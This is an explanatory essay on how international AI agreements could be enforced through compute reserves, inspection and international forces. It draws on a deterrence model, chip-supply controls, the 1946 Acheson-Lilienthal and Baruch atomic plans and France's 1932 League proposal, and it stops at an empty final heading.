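# Enforcing international AI agreements with reserves and inspectors, without a world government

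## How an agreement between states can be enforced

Enforcing an international agreement means whatever the parties do to keep one another from breaking it. An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) might cap the computing power that any country uses for a single system, or halt the building of more capable systems for some years. A state that kept such a promise while a rival secretly broke it could fall far behind, so each government will want to know before it signs what would happen to a state that cheated. Police and courts enforce agreements within a country, but no body does this between states, and few governments would give that power to a world government.

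Diplomats and scholars looking for something weaker than a world government have repeatedly proposed three instruments, from the disarmament talks of the 1930s to recent plans for AI. An enforcement reserve is a stock of weapons, material or computing power under international control, which its keepers can deny to a violator or use against it. (A supply reserve has the milder purpose of supplying states that keep the rules, so that they need no production of their own.) An inspection force is a standing body of inspectors with a legal right of entry, with or without armed backing. An international armed force consists of troops, ships or aircraft under international command.

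### Why a treaty between great powers has no police

The UN Security Council is the closest thing states have to a police force. The UN Charter is based on the sovereign equality of members and bars the UN from intervening in their domestic affairs, except to carry out enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Under that chapter, if the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, it may call on all members to cut trade and communications with the offender. If that is not enough, it may use air, sea or land forces.

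The Council has broad powers on paper, but a decision needs nine of its fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but the Charter doesn't require this for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. The Council also has no troops of its own. Members promise to supply them only under special agreements, which each state must first ratify.

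Any serious limit on AI would need both the United States and China, and each can veto action by the UN Security Council. The Council might enforce such a limit against a smaller country, but against either of these two, the other parties could rely only on what they can do themselves and whatever they set up beforehand.

### From detection to action

Enforcing an agreement takes four steps: detecting a possible violation, judging that it is one, deciding on a response, and carrying out the response. Different bodies usually handle these steps, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

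The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, but it has limited means of pressing them to comply. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, inspectors report to the director general, who passes the report to the agency's Board of Governors for a formal finding. The board must also call on the state to correct the problem and report the case to the Security Council. If the state does nothing, the board may suspend or end the agency's assistance, according to VCDNP (2023), a Vienna centre for research on disarmament. Only the Council or individual governments can go further. VCDNP (2022) counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year.

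Iran was attacked nearly fifteen months before the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance over uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had spent years investigating. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The board reported the breach to the Security Council only on 9 September 2026, as Reuters wrote in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China voted against the report, and both can veto any Council action that follows. AFP, in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), called the move largely symbolic.

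By November 2025 the Council had reimposed six earlier resolutions on Iran, as the British ambassador noted in Kitsell (2025), *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*. Governments had in effect made that decision in 2015, when they agreed to a clause that would bring the old sanctions back unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto therefore could not save Iran from them. The military action, by contrast, came from two states that did not wait for a Council decision, and it damaged the first step. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites or accounted for its enriched uranium. Before the attacks, it had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% purity, which by an IAEA yardstick is enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

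In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what states would do after detecting a treaty violation. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, returned to the question after four decades of treaties. He found more mechanisms for compliance but few cases in which anyone had restored it, apart from those that followed a change of regime. One reason was that allies often doubted American evidence, and some found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it. Another was that when a violation does not endanger most of a treaty's members, they may not form a coalition against the violator. Arab and other Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's breach, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. Governments that want to respond must then agree on how. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), in its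 study of past violations, considered responses ranging from inaction and accommodation through economic sanctions to military force.

### Denial and punishment

The threat of enforcement can deter violations in two ways. Deterrence by denial persuades a state that its violation will fail because others will seize the material, cut off the supply or match the new weapon before it brings any advantage. Deterrence by punishment persuades the state that the punishment will outweigh the gains, even if the violation succeeds. An enforcement reserve can do either, since its keepers can withhold a stock from the violator or use it against them. Inspectors cannot deter a state on their own, but both kinds of deterrence depend on their warning.

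Iklé drew a similar distinction between measures that only restore the military situation that would have existed without the agreement and measures that go further. He thought restoration was a weak deterrent. In Roberts's account, Iklé described the violator's reasoning as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the violator goes undetected, it wins, and if the others catch it, it ends up roughly where it would have been without the agreement. Punishment would leave a violator that is caught worse off than that. But the states that punish must accept higher defence spending and a greater risk of an arms race than restoration would involve, and a violator may doubt that they will.

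### When deterrence holds

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, stated the first condition of deterrence: the risk of detection will not stop a violator unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains. Write *p* for the chance, as the violator sees it, that an effective response arrives in time, *L* for the loss that the response inflicts and *G* for the gain from a violation that succeeds. The agreement deters when

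*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*.

*p* covers all four steps, so it is low for a state that expects inspectors to catch it but expects nobody to act. Under pure restoration, the response only takes away the gain, so *L* shrinks to whatever the violator wasted on the attempt. The condition then fails unless that waste is large or *p* is close to 1.

The second condition concerns time. A breakout is an attempt to gain a forbidden capability before others can respond, and for deterrence to hold

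detection delay + decision delay + action delay < breakout time,

where the decision delay includes the time for judging the evidence. The response window is what remains once the violation has come to light: the time between its discovery and the point after which others can no longer answer it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, has built a formal model of this window for a pause in AI development. Strictly speaking, punishment could still follow a successful breakout. In practice the new capability may protect its owner, and Roberts warned that illicit weapons could serve as trump cards against an intervention.

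The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to satisfy the second condition by giving governments more time to decide how to respond to a breakout. The White House defined Iran's breakout time as the time it would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon, and said the deal would extend this from two or three months to at least a year. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* points out that building the weapon would take longer still. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* describes the deal as combining that year with inspections that would detect a breakout promptly and a mechanism to punish it.

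Critics replied that a breakout time of one year might not be enough. *The Iran Time Bomb*, an opinion piece reposted by the Bahraini research centre Derasat, argued that several US intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and the nuclear laboratories would all want to examine the data behind a warning, and that months might pass before the president saw a firm case. That is a partisan estimate, but the delay it describes is real, and an international body would add the delays of its other members. The one-year breakout time was also temporary. President Obama acknowledged that it would shrink again as restrictions expired (Alabama Public Radio, 2015).

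Inspection can succeed while enforcement fails, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a treaty forbids training AI systems above a certain size, and one member secretly equips a data centre to train one. The member needs ten months from the first delivery of chips to the finished system.

| Step | Delay (invented) | Complete at end of month |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors find the site | 3 months | 3 |
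| A technical panel confirms the violation | 2 months | 5 |
| The treaty's council agrees to cut off chips and impose sanctions | 5 months | 10 |
| Members carry out the measures | 2 months | 12 |

The inspectors did well, leaving seven months to respond, but the other steps took nine. Even if the inspectors had found the site in half the time, the measures would have come two weeks too late. If the council had decided in two months, the measures would have been in place with a month to spare.

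In the first condition, take the same case with a gain of 100, a loss of 150 and inspectors who catch 95% of violations. The state has watched the council at work and thinks there is a 20% chance that the council will decide in time. If everything else goes well, *p* is 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.19. The expected loss is then 28.5 and the expected gain 81, so the state expects to benefit from cheating. Perfect inspection would hardly change this, because *p* would rise only to 0.20, for an expected loss of 30 and an expected gain of 80. If the chance of a timely decision were 80%, with inspection still at 95%, *p* would be 0.76. The expected loss would then be 114 and the expected gain 24, so the state would expect to lose by cheating.

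### What states give up

Faster decisions and surer inspection both cost states some of their freedom to refuse. Five steps cover the range, in rising order.

1. Reporting. The state declares its own activities to the other parties or to an international body.
2. Inspection that can be refused. Inspectors visit, but the state may turn them away from a particular site without breaking the agreement.
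3. Inspection that cannot be refused. The state consents once, in the treaty, and has no lawful right to say no afterwards. A challenge inspection, at short notice and at another party's request, reaches this step only if the treaty leaves no right of refusal.
4. International ownership of facilities on national soil. An international body owns and runs the plant, and the host state cannot lawfully use it on its own account. The American plans of 1946 for atomic energy belong here.
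5. A standing force able to coerce members. An international command can compel a state physically.

States begin to transfer sovereignty at step 3, in the sense that they give an international body power to decide or coerce on their territory without their consent in the particular case. The scale ranks legal commitments, so below step 5 a government can still physically keep inspectors out and accept the consequences, as Iran has done. Most treaties also give states a lawful way out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that many include a right of withdrawal to preserve the signatories' sovereignty, although parties have sometimes disputed whether a particular withdrawal was legitimate.

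Enforcement can compromise a country's security as well as its sovereignty. Even a declaration at step 1 may show a rival where a country keeps its most valuable computers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues treat this tension between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

### Why computing power is the thing to control

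Most advanced AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the weights until the system performs well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to this process: data, algorithms (the procedures that the computers follow) and compute (the processing power that specialised AI chips supply). A large training run often needs thousands of these chips, linked into a cluster inside a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Running the finished system for users also takes compute.

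States can control chips more easily than data, algorithms or model weights, which are information. Anyone who has a trained model's weights can copy them to another machine, and no inspector can be sure of having found every copy. A chip is a physical object that can be in only one place at a time. Somebody has to manufacture, ship, house, power and cool it, and a supplier can refuse to deliver it. Inspectors can also count chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert the counts into H100-equivalents, which measure performance relative to one H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia.

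One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. A control system would therefore need the cooperation of only a few firms and governments at the start of the supply chain.

The same brief lists ways around such controls. Smugglers can divert chips before anyone registers them, and a developer can rent capacity in another country. Devices built into the hardware might report on its use, but expert estimates of how hard this would be range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Better algorithms also make a fixed cap on chips less effective each year, because they let the same number of chips produce a more capable system. Harack and colleagues assumed the worst about such improvements, and also that developers could spread training over many small data centres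 with little loss of efficiency. They still judged that states could verify rules for computing in data centres after a few years of serious effort, though not with what exists today.

How long an AI breakout would take depends largely on what the violator already owns. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites about four months for the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and twelve months for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site, which would use roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A state starting from nothing would need that long before it could begin training, but one with enough chips already in its data centres could skip construction, leaving the other parties only the length of the training run to find out, decide and act.

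## The 1946 plans to put atomic energy under an international authority

American officials faced the problem of breakout in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. A reactor that supplies power can also make plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel a bomb. A country could therefore promise to use atomic energy only peacefully, build its reactors openly and still get most of the way to a weapon. The officials proposed that an international authority, rather than any country, should own and run such plants, which would be located in many countries. This arrangement is step 4 on the scale of what states give up.

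In December 1945, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow and agreed to set up a UN commission on atomic energy. The Soviet side had put the subject last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which turned to five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, led them. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three business executives. They worked for about seven weeks and in March 1946 produced what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

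### Why the consultants gave up on inspection alone

The usual proposal at the time was to outlaw atomic weapons and send inspectors to check compliance. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began by studying this idea in some detail and unanimously rejected it. They concluded that inspectors could not protect law-abiding states as long as national governments were free to produce fissile material, the plutonium or uranium-235 that powers a bomb.

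The technical objection to relying on inspection alone was that peaceful and military atomic work share most of their steps. No single checkpoint was reliable enough, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards and understand each plant as well as its operators did. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the science, and its staff would struggle to look for a factory based on a principle they didn't know.

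The consultants gave more weight to the human difficulties. A single diffusion plant for separating uranium-235 would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would question staff of any rank, keep track of where scientists worked and see some industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. They also doubted that able people would want a job looking for bad faith, and compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition. Some governments would obstruct or bribe inspectors, or be accused of it. Above all, national rivalry would continue, and a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret work.

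Military planners were no more hopeful. In a paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which the Department of State later published, they wrote that they did not expect a realistic system of inspection and that any nation with an atomic industry would be close to having a bomb. Time reported that General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, told senators that inspectors would have to go everywhere, even into private houses.

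### What the authority would own and run

The consultants proposed that only an international body be allowed to mine uranium or run reactors that make plutonium. Any other such mine or reactor would be recognizable as a violation as soon as somebody saw it, whatever its owner intended. If nations could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would still have to work out where the ore went. The proposal would still require inspectors, but looking for prohibited mines and reactors is much easier than judging the purpose of permitted ones.

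A treaty would therefore create an Atomic Development Authority under the UN and assign it every activity that the consultants considered dangerous. They called an activity dangerous if, as it stood or after small alterations, it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining raw material, producing enough fissile material of the right quality, and turning it into a weapon.

| Activity | Who would carry it out |
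|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority only |
| Enriching uranium-235 | The Authority only |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting it | The Authority only |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only |
| Large power reactors that burn denatured fuel | Nations and firms, under supervision |
| Small research reactors | Nations and firms, under licence |
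| Using radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Nations and firms, with no safety limits |

The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, mine them, run the refineries and keep the stockpiles. Its geologists would need access to every country and a right to return to any region as knowledge improved. The consultants wanted the Authority to develop atomic energy as well as police it, partly because interesting work would attract better people and partly because its staff would then recognise new dangers, which is also why they wanted it to do research on explosives.

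Denatured fuel was fissile material mixed with a substance that spoiled it for bombs but not for reactors. A country could remove the denaturant, but only with complex installations and considerable skill. The consultants thought a country that diverted the fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs, because it would have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel of radioactive waste, separate out the denaturant and build weapons plants.

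That estimate depended heavily on denaturing, which soon came into question. Groves convened leading scientists from the bomb project to assess how much safety denaturing gave, according to a Department of State press notice of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). By June the American delegate at the UN was saying the public seemed to have overestimated it.

Countries that built the permitted power reactors would have depended on the Authority for fuel. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor that made the fuel. About half of all atomic power would therefore have remained an international monopoly. The Authority's stock of denatured fuel would have been a supply reserve, and it could presumably have stopped deliveries to a country that broke the rules.

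International control was conceivable because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of either occur only under special geological conditions, so there were relatively few places to watch. The consultants wanted a system that would work for the next decade or two, and thought the physics was settled enough for that.

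Proponents of joint control of AI chips seek a similar bottleneck in computing. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about technologies such as AI, and warned that the comparison is imperfect. States controlled and funded early nuclear technology, while private companies are the main developers of AI. The nuclear supply chain also appears easier to control without much disruption to industry.

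### Strategic balance

International ownership would not stop a government from sending soldiers into a plant on its own territory. The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend its plants against the host country, and thought a UN guard could be little more than a token. Instead, the treaty would set principles for locating plants and stockpiles so that a "strategic balance" existed among nations. A country that seized the plants on its soil would know that its rivals could respond by seizing similar plants on theirs.

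A seizure would also serve as a warning. Barnard and colleagues wanted unmistakable danger signals, early enough for other nations to act "alone or in concert". Interference with an international plant was the clearest signal they could think of. A government that took one by force would reveal its intentions before it had a bomb. Detecting and judging the violation, two of the four steps of enforcement, would take almost no time. The consultants left the other two steps, deciding and acting, to whichever nations were willing.

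The length of the warning depended on what the country seized. A reactor with denatured fuel was estimated to give two or three years, and a plant that produced pure fissile material would give less. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the UN in June, said that a country that seized such a plant might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He thought a country that started from nothing would need several years. The plan would therefore have shortened the time needed to build a bomb for any country that had no atomic industry until the Authority built one there, but the other countries would have seen when it started.

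Someone also had to choose where the plants would go. The Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946) record that Baruch's staff discussed this on 22 August with American officers from the Military Staff Committee, the body of senior officers from the five permanent members that advises the Security Council. Ferdinand Eberstadt, one of Baruch's associates, did not want the Authority to have unlimited power over locations and suggested that it should need the committee's approval. Admiral Turner thought the choice would be easy, because the five powers were also the main industrial countries and the primary plants would logically go to them. Eberstadt pointed out that poorer countries would press for plants too. If Turner was right, strategic balance would have worked only among the five, because no other country would have had a plant to seize in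 reply.

### Baruch's punishments and the veto

Baruch was a financier who had served presidents in various roles since the First World War. In his speech of 14 June 1946, the text of Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority and most of its powers but put punishment at the centre. The treaty was to fix penalties for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
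- possessing or separating bomb material illegally;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms.

Baruch said the penalties should be as serious as the nations wished and as immediate and certain as possible. He also raised the idea of punishing individuals, on the principles of the Nuremberg trials, but he named no army, embargo or other measure for punishing a state.

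Baruch wanted to remove the veto only where it would protect a state that had broken its promise not to develop or use atomic energy for destruction. He argued that a bomb might follow a violation too quickly for a long debate. In terms of the second condition for deterrence, he was trying to shorten the decision delay. He did much less about the action delay, because even after a vote to punish a great power, someone would still have to carry out the punishment.

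For the great powers, giving up the veto over punishments was a larger concession than international ownership of plants. Each would have agreed in advance that the others could vote to punish it, possibly by war, and that it could not lawfully stop them. The Soviet Union had more reason to object than the United States, which could then usually count on a majority of the Security Council's eleven members.

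### The Soviet counter-proposals and the order of steps

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that put disarmament first. States would sign a convention against making, storing or using atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones, which only the United States had, within months. The encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan* notes that the Soviet Union also opposed automatic sanctions. Gromyko's draft left each state to punish violations under its own laws, and he defended the veto. The plan relied on little more than each state's promise, and gave other states no reliable way to check whether that state was keeping it.

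The Americans wanted controls before disarmament. Under Baruch's offer, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an adequate system was working and the punishments were in place. Acheson's committee described a transfer in stages, in which the Authority would take over raw materials, then production plants and finally explosives. Groves told the August meeting that this would take at least five years even if the stages overlapped. The consultants had also required that a country such as the United States remain relatively secure if the whole plan collapsed. Even the first disclosures worried the committee, which estimated that the information needed for the negotiations might save a capable country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme.

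The same order looked one-sided to the Soviet Union, which would have to admit foreign geologists and give up its ores early on, while the United States kept its bombs until near the end. The Soviet Union also had no assurance about who would decide that the end had come. John Hancock, Baruch's deputy on the delegation, admitted in August that the United States could not settle this alone and that the treaty would have to name the conditions and who would judge them. General Kenney suggested the Military Staff Committee as the judge, and saw keeping the veto as an advantage. Eberstadt thought this a very good idea, at least for some of the conditions. The Americans were therefore considering a veto over the surrender of their own bombs, although they wanted none over punishments.

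In the February draft of *The Absolute Weapon*, a group of Yale scholars (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) argued that transferring American plants to the UN would mean little to the Soviet Union if the plants stayed in America, because in a war the United States would use whatever was within its reach. They also thought that few states would accept an American assurance that the bombs would be used only against an aggressor, especially while the United States decided who the aggressor was.

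By November Acheson saw no advantage in starting with the easy questions. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Lindsay, 1946) records him telling Baruch's staff that they should begin with the fundamentals of control. According to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (1946), the Soviet representative did not join the discussion of the draft report in late December, and the Polish representative reserved his government's position on the report as a whole. The commission adopted the report at the end of the month by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block them.

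Negotiations continued for more than a year. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an international commission that would periodically inspect declared mines and plants and could investigate suspected violations. Governments would still own the facilities, and the Security Council would remain responsible for punishment. The proposal was a real move towards inspection, but it resembled the system the American consultants had rejected at the outset.

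The majority on the commission kept international ownership and wrote more of the strategic balance into the treaty. Quotas would divide production and dangerous plants among countries, so that the Authority could not favour one of them. The Authority would make only as much nuclear fuel as peaceful projects needed and keep its stocks small, so that a host country would have less to seize. Some of these provisions answered concerns from the August meeting, where Hancock had asked for quotas to prevent one nation from hoarding material while another's deposits ran down. The General Assembly approved the majority plan in 1948, but the Soviet Union never accepted it. The agency that states created in 1957 inspects nuclear plants that governments and companies own.

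### Atomic bombs held for use against a violator

Baruch had left open what would happen to the American bombs and what force would back the punishments. Some of his advisers linked the two questions. If an international body kept some of the bombs, they would literally be an enforcement reserve. The American diplomatic papers of 1946 contain several versions of this idea, all of them suggestions in letters or conversation.

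After Baruch wrote to senior officers on 24 May to ask for advice, Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief military aide, recommended a treaty that outlawed the use of atomic bombs in war except in retaliation for an unlawful atomic attack. A majority of the Security Council would have to authorise the retaliation first, and no member could veto it. Leahy thought that even the most aggressive nations would hesitate if retaliation in kind was practically certain. But his treaty would have punished a country only for using a bomb, not for building one or seizing a plant. He did not explain who would hold the weapons, and he wanted no limit on American production until inspectors had tested their methods and found them effective.

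The question came up again at the meeting of 22 August, whose notes the Department of State has published. Hancock said that the delegation had not decided whether any bombs should exist anywhere. A world without them seemed simpler to him, but it raised the problem of how to deal with a violator, and Baruch wanted the officers' help with that.

Kenney proposed that the United States keep a stockpile in trust and make it available to a UN force, which did not yet exist, when the Security Council called for it. Eberstadt did not think other nations would accept this. He saw two alternatives. Countries could turn over a quota of bombs to a common pool, which the UN force would have to possess physically, or there could be no bombs at all, which he thought closer to the aims of the United Nations. General Lemnitzer objected that although having no bombs might be easier to agree on, a nation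 would have more reason to get some and use them if no international body had any.

Eberstadt then suggested trying the options in sequence. The United States would first hold the bombs as a trustee, the UN force would take possession later, and finally everyone would see them destroyed. Fred Searls, another member of the delegation, fully agreed. Mr. Gordon noted that as long as bombs existed, there would be very little warning, since a country could use one at once. If the powers destroyed them all, a violator would first have to make new ones, giving the others considerably longer to respond. Turner replied that existing bombs would make reprisal much quicker and more effective. Both were right, because a reserve of bombs shortens the action delay but also shortens the breakout time of anyone who can take control of it.

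General Cabell raised the possibility of keeping the bombs but dividing their components among several powers, so that no country could assemble a weapon alone. The Security Council would call in the parts when it needed them. Those present objected that a great power could veto the call. Even if a simple majority could give the order, they saw that the delay would rule out instant use, which was the purpose of keeping bombs. The notes do not mention that a violator holding an essential component could also refuse to hand it over.

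The notes record no decision for any of these versions. Turner wanted a final opinion from the Joint Chiefs before the United States committed to destroying its bombs, and Hancock ended by asking the officers for more views.

### Whether a host would have gained by seizing a plant

Without a bomb reserve, the plan depended on strategic balance and on whatever punishment the other powers could manage. Strategic balance reduced the gain from cheating (*G* in the first condition). Unlike Baruch's punishments, it also did not need a council's agreement, because each rival could respond on its own territory.

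A hypothetical example shows how far this protection went. Suppose a country seizes a production plant and needs Baruch's twelve months to make a bomb. Its rivals hesitate for three months, seize the plants on their own soil and then also need twelve months, so the first country gets its bomb three months before they do. Baruch presumed that no nation would start a war with only one bomb, so a three-month lead might not be worth the alarm that the seizure would cause. But suppose the country had secretly built the weapons works beforehand and needs only four months. Its rivals still finish in month fifteen, which gives it an eleven-month lead. That might be enough time to build a small arsenal and threaten anyone who tried to catch up.

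Strategic balance would thus have deterred an unprepared country better than a prepared one. The Authority's inspectors were supposed to find secret preparations, but Groves told the August meeting that it would not be difficult to hide any of the Oak Ridge enrichment processes inside one of America's larger industrial plants. The United States also had a head start even without cheating, because its engineers had already built bombs and inspection could not remove that knowledge.

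Even when it worked, strategic balance only restored equality. A caught violator would lose its lead as its neighbours armed, and the result would be the arms race the plan was meant to prevent. Iklé's later objection to restoration applies here, because a country that thought it could win the race risked little by starting it. For a seizure to leave the country worse off, other states also had to punish it, and the United States was the most likely to do so.

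On 5 April, Hancock heard Oppenheimer discuss the consultants' plan at Baruch's home. He noted in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Oppenheimer seemed to have great faith that Americans would act quickly if a foreign nation broke the rules. Hancock was doubtful. He recalled that everyone had known in the 1930s that Germany and Japan were rearming, and he doubted that official proof would have taken the United States to war. He wrote that an atomic attack on a country merely because it had broken an agreement would put a great strain on American morals, and he called this the crux of the issue. Baruch's proposal to remove the veto two months later did not resolve it, because a majority vote to authorise war against the Soviet Union could not make Americans willing to fight.

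The threat would have been more believable against a small host country, because the great powers could have retaken the plant at little risk to themselves. It was doubtful against one of the five, where Turner thought the main plants would be.

### Why the negotiations failed

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had more than enough causes. American and Soviet expectations were far apart, the two countries had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. They think the attempt was serious. Influential people in the one country with the bomb considered giving up their monopoly, and some hard-headed officials supported international control. But this support was often tenuous or cynical, and by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had.

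A rival explanation is that neither side wanted an agreement. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls the UN debate a debate in name only. On this view, the United States wanted to keep its monopoly while it lasted, the Soviet Union wanted its own bomb, and each offered terms it knew the other would refuse. Soviet work on a bomb had accelerated after Hiroshima and continued during the talks.

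The American papers give this explanation some support. According to Hancock, Oppenheimer thought the plan entirely incompatible with the existing Soviet system and wanted to make an honourable offer to learn whether Moscow was willing to cooperate. In August Hancock told the officers that the delegation did not intend to compromise on its basic principles. Groves wanted the talks to show the world that Russia had been given every chance, so that the United States would have support for whatever it did after a refusal. But at the same meeting, Baruch's staff worked through stages, sites and the fate of the bombs in more detail than a show would have needed. Eberstadt opposed even drafting an alternative plan, because he feared others would think the first was meant to fail and suspect an atomic alliance against Russia.

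Soviet intentions are harder to judge. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they had much less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side, so their account is weighted towards the American side. Their explanation still seems better for the United States, where officials had differing aims, but the rival view may well be right about the Soviet Union. A government determined to have its own bomb would have refused any plan that put its uranium in foreign hands, with or without a veto.

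Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, partly attributes the plan's failure to its strategic assumptions. By this account, Baruch played down deterrence and defences and focused too much on attacks on cities. That encouraged very tight controls, but it also fed an intense fear of the Soviets, which made agreement on any controls impractical. This criticism has some force because the more dangerous a single hidden bomb appears, the more access and authority a control body needs, and the less a suspicious government will want to grant them. But it is hard to see how a looser plan would have dealt with a government that seized a plant and could have a bomb twelve months later.

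## Armed forces under international command, 1932 to 1963

In 1946 Baruch demanded that no country be able to veto punishment, but he never said who would carry it out. Other plans began with that question. In 1932 France offered to put bombers, warships and heavy guns at the disposal of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. In the UN Charter of 1945, member states promised troops to the Security Council, and in 1961 the United States proposed a UN Peace Force stronger than any national army. None of these forces was created, but their planners had to settle, or at least debate, what weapons an international force would hold, who would command it and where it would keep its bases.

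### The bombers France offered to the League

When the World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, France had much larger armed forces than Germany. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany military aircraft, tanks and submarines after the First World War, and Germany now wanted equal rights. Germany had invaded France twice since 1870, and the French government had said it would cut its forces only if Britain and the United States made new commitments to France's security. On 5 February, before the general debate began, the French war minister, André Tardieu, proposed a plan.

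The proposals of the French Delegation (1932) sorted aircraft by weight and left the limits for experts to fill in.

| Aircraft | Who could own them | Who would control them |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest military aircraft | The League | The League |
| Medium military aircraft | States that promised them to the League | The owner, until the League called for them |
| Light military aircraft | Any state | The owner |
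| Large civil aircraft | Mainly an international transport service | The service, until the League requisitioned them |

Under the plan, states would have transferred their heaviest bombers to the League, creating an enforcement reserve. The League would have decided where to station these bombers and organised their command. It would also have had a permanent right to inspect the medium aircraft. The plan included controls on civil aircraft because a country could otherwise have given up its bombers and used large airliners to carry bombs instead.

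France proposed that states could own heavy long-range artillery, large submarines, and capital ships that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns above 8 inches only if they promised to lend these weapons to the League against an aggressor. It also proposed a police force, made up of national contingents under a command arranged by the League, which could enter any threatened area to prevent a war. A larger force would help victims of aggression. For a war in Europe, France offered an army division, a naval division and a group of aircraft, with more if the aggressor shared a border with France.

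Tardieu's idea of giving the most dangerous weapons to an international force had an advocate in Britain, the Welsh philanthropist David Davies, who had inherited a business empire and £2 million (Lawry, 2022, *Solving the ‘Problem’ of the Twentieth Century*). Davies's 700-page book, *The Problem of the Twentieth Century* (1930), argued that the League had failed to end war because nobody had put pooled force behind its rules. Reviewing the book, The Spectator (1930) noted that French statesmen had returned to this principle in various forms since the peace conference of 1919.

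Davies divided weapons by what a government needed them for. He reasoned that a state needs rifles and other light arms to keep order at home, but needs more powerful weapons only to fight other states. A review at Aberystwyth University, *David Davies The Problem of the Twentieth Century*, explains that he called this the principle of differentiation and wanted the international police to hold the more powerful weapons. These were the weapons that had changed the First World War, such as aircraft, tanks and poison gas. Countries would keep the weapons they had owned before 1914.

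Davies's force would have been much harder to defy than Tardieu's. Under Davies's plan, a violator would have had no modern weapons to match the force's, at least until its factories could produce them. Under Tardieu's plan, most of the League's strength at sea and on land would have come from ships and guns that states still manned themselves. The violator would have kept its own, and any government that preferred to stay neutral could have kept its ships in port.

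Two clauses of the French plan made this worse. A country that suffered an unlawful air attack could take back everything it had promised to the League just by notifying the League, and in a real war both sides would probably have claimed to be the victim. Also, no state had to send troops unless the total reached a minimum and the main powers contributed in fair proportion, so one large country's refusal could have released all the others. France said that the plan also needed compulsory arbitration, a definition of the aggressor and some guarantee of quick decisions. These would have determined the decision delay, but France left their details for later.

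The League's own bombers would not have depended on last-minute loans of aircraft, but they would have been based at airfields in member countries, where a host government could have seized them, as it could have seized an atomic plant under the 1946 plan. France also wanted to share orders for civil aircraft fairly among national industries, which would have kept open the factories that a country needed to rearm.

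### Why the French plan failed

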